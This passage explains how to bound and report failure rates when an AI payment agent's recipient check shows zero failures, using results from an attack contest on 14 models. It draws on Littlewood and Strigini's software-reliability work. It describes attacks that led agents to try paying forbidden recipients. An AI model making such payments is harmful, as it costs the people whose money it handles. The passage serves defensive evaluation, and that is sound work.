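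The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% error rate among the 14 models. Solving (1 − *p*)^790 = 0.05/14 gives a bound of 0.71%, nearly twice the uncorrected one. For reporting several intervals from a small test, Arawjo recommends the slightly less strict Šidák correction, which also gives 0.71% here. The correction has to count all 14 models, not just the five with no observed failures, because the deployer would have considered any model that had none.

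Some of the five models with no observed failures may have had none by chance. On average, the models failed in between 0.2% and 0.7% of sessions. If every model had a true failure rate of 0.2%, each would have a 21% chance of showing no failures in its test, so we would expect about three of the 14 to show none. The difference between three and five is too small to show that these five models are safer than the others.

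Uchibeke gives three reasons for keeping the check anyway. First, all 14 models requested payments at similar rates, between 33.1% and 39.9% of single-turn evaluations at these levels on the attacks that every model received. The five differed from the others in whom they tried to pay. This reason is weak, because a model that tries to pay only approved recipients is following the policy. Second, the models' ranking at Level 1, where they were free to pay anyone, didn't predict which would fail at Levels 2 to 4. This reason is stronger, since it suggests that a zero in one setup may not carry over to another. Third, the contest doesn't show how well a model would resist future attackers.

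A deployer who prefers one of the five models could retest it on new attacks. The simple formula would apply to the new results without a correction, because the deployer would have chosen the model before seeing them. If 790 new sessions also had no failures, the bound from those sessions alone would be 0.38%.

### Patching and starting again

Many developers test an agent until it fails, patch it and start again, then report the final clean run. The rule of three doesn't hold for a run selected this way. Suppose the true failure rate is just over 1% and the patches do nothing. Each run of 299 sessions has about a 5% chance of being clean, and a clean run would appear to support an upper bound of 1%. After 20 runs, the developer has a 64% chance of at least one clean run, and with enough runs, getting one is almost certain.

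Stopping a test early is less of a problem when it has had no failures. If a tester planned 1,000 sessions but ran out of money after 600, 3/600 is still a valid upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is not valid if the tester leaves out an earlier run that failed.

After a patch, earlier clean results also come from a different version of the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make the system. For example, a developer could fix the attack that beat an agent by adding a line to its prompt, and accidentally make it more willing to trust forged bank messages. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure caused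 by the repair.

Patching also helps less over time, because frequent faults show up first and the rest are rare. In test data from a command and control system, testing had taken about 22 times the average running time between failures when that average reached about 290 units, and about 70 times the new average when it reached about 1,050 units. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

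### How many clean sessions a low rate requires

A tester can solve the exact formula for the number of failure-free sessions a given bound requires. The table applies to independent sessions and a scorer that misses no failures.

| Upper bound to support | Clean sessions at 95% confidence | Clean sessions at 99% confidence | Sessions at 95% confidence if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | about 470 |
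| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 47,000 |

APort Vault's 790 sessions at Levels 2 to 4 are enough to put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, but not 0.1%. A bound of 0.01% would take about 38 contests of the same size with no failures. Even then, a bank facing a million hostile sessions couldn't rule out 100 thefts.

Aviation engineers faced this problem before payment agents existed, because critical computers in airliners often must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a tester starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees no failures in *t*₀ hours, the chance of getting through another *t* hours without a failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The tester should therefore give only even odds that the system will run for another *t*₀ hours without failing. To give even odds of a billion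 hours without a failure, the tester would first need to observe a billion such hours, or about 114,000 years.

By the same reasoning, someone who knew nothing about APort Vault's check beforehand should put the chance that the next 790 sessions would all be clean at about 50%. A uniform prior on the failure rate per session gives almost the same answer.

A tester can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with good reasons to trust the system, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those reasons rather than on the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that an engineer who wants a typical time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must practically believe the million-hour figure before testing begins. A company's record provides only modest support. If all *n* of its previous products met their target and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini give the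 chance that the next one will too as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 11 in 12 for ten products.

Adding a second check reduces failures by less than multiplying the two bounds would imply. If two checks each let through 2.0% of forbidden requests and failed independently, together they would let through 0.04%. But in experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for every team. Similarly, an unusual address format might be hard for both payment checks and get past them.

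A mathematical proof could remove the need for huge tests. A check that compares a recipient with a list is simple enough that a developer could plausibly prove its code correct. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of none that qualified. But a proof applies to a model of the software, which the real system may not match. Proving that the check compares recipients correctly wouldn't show that the bank had loaded the right list or that every payment passed through the check.

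*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### A sentence for reporting a zero

A report of zero failures should say what counted as a failure, what the trials were and how often the safeguard had anything to stop. It should also name the method behind the bound, and say whether the tester picked the system after seeing results or patched it during the test. Neither applies to the check's zero at Levels 2 to 4, which could be reported like this:

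In replays of 2,809 attacks from 790 contest sessions on 14 models, the check received 148 requests to pay a forbidden recipient, and no payment reached one while the check was in place. Some multi-turn runs are missing from this data. If sessions are independent and future ones resemble these, at most 0.38% of sessions would contain a payment to a forbidden recipient (one-sided 95% bound).
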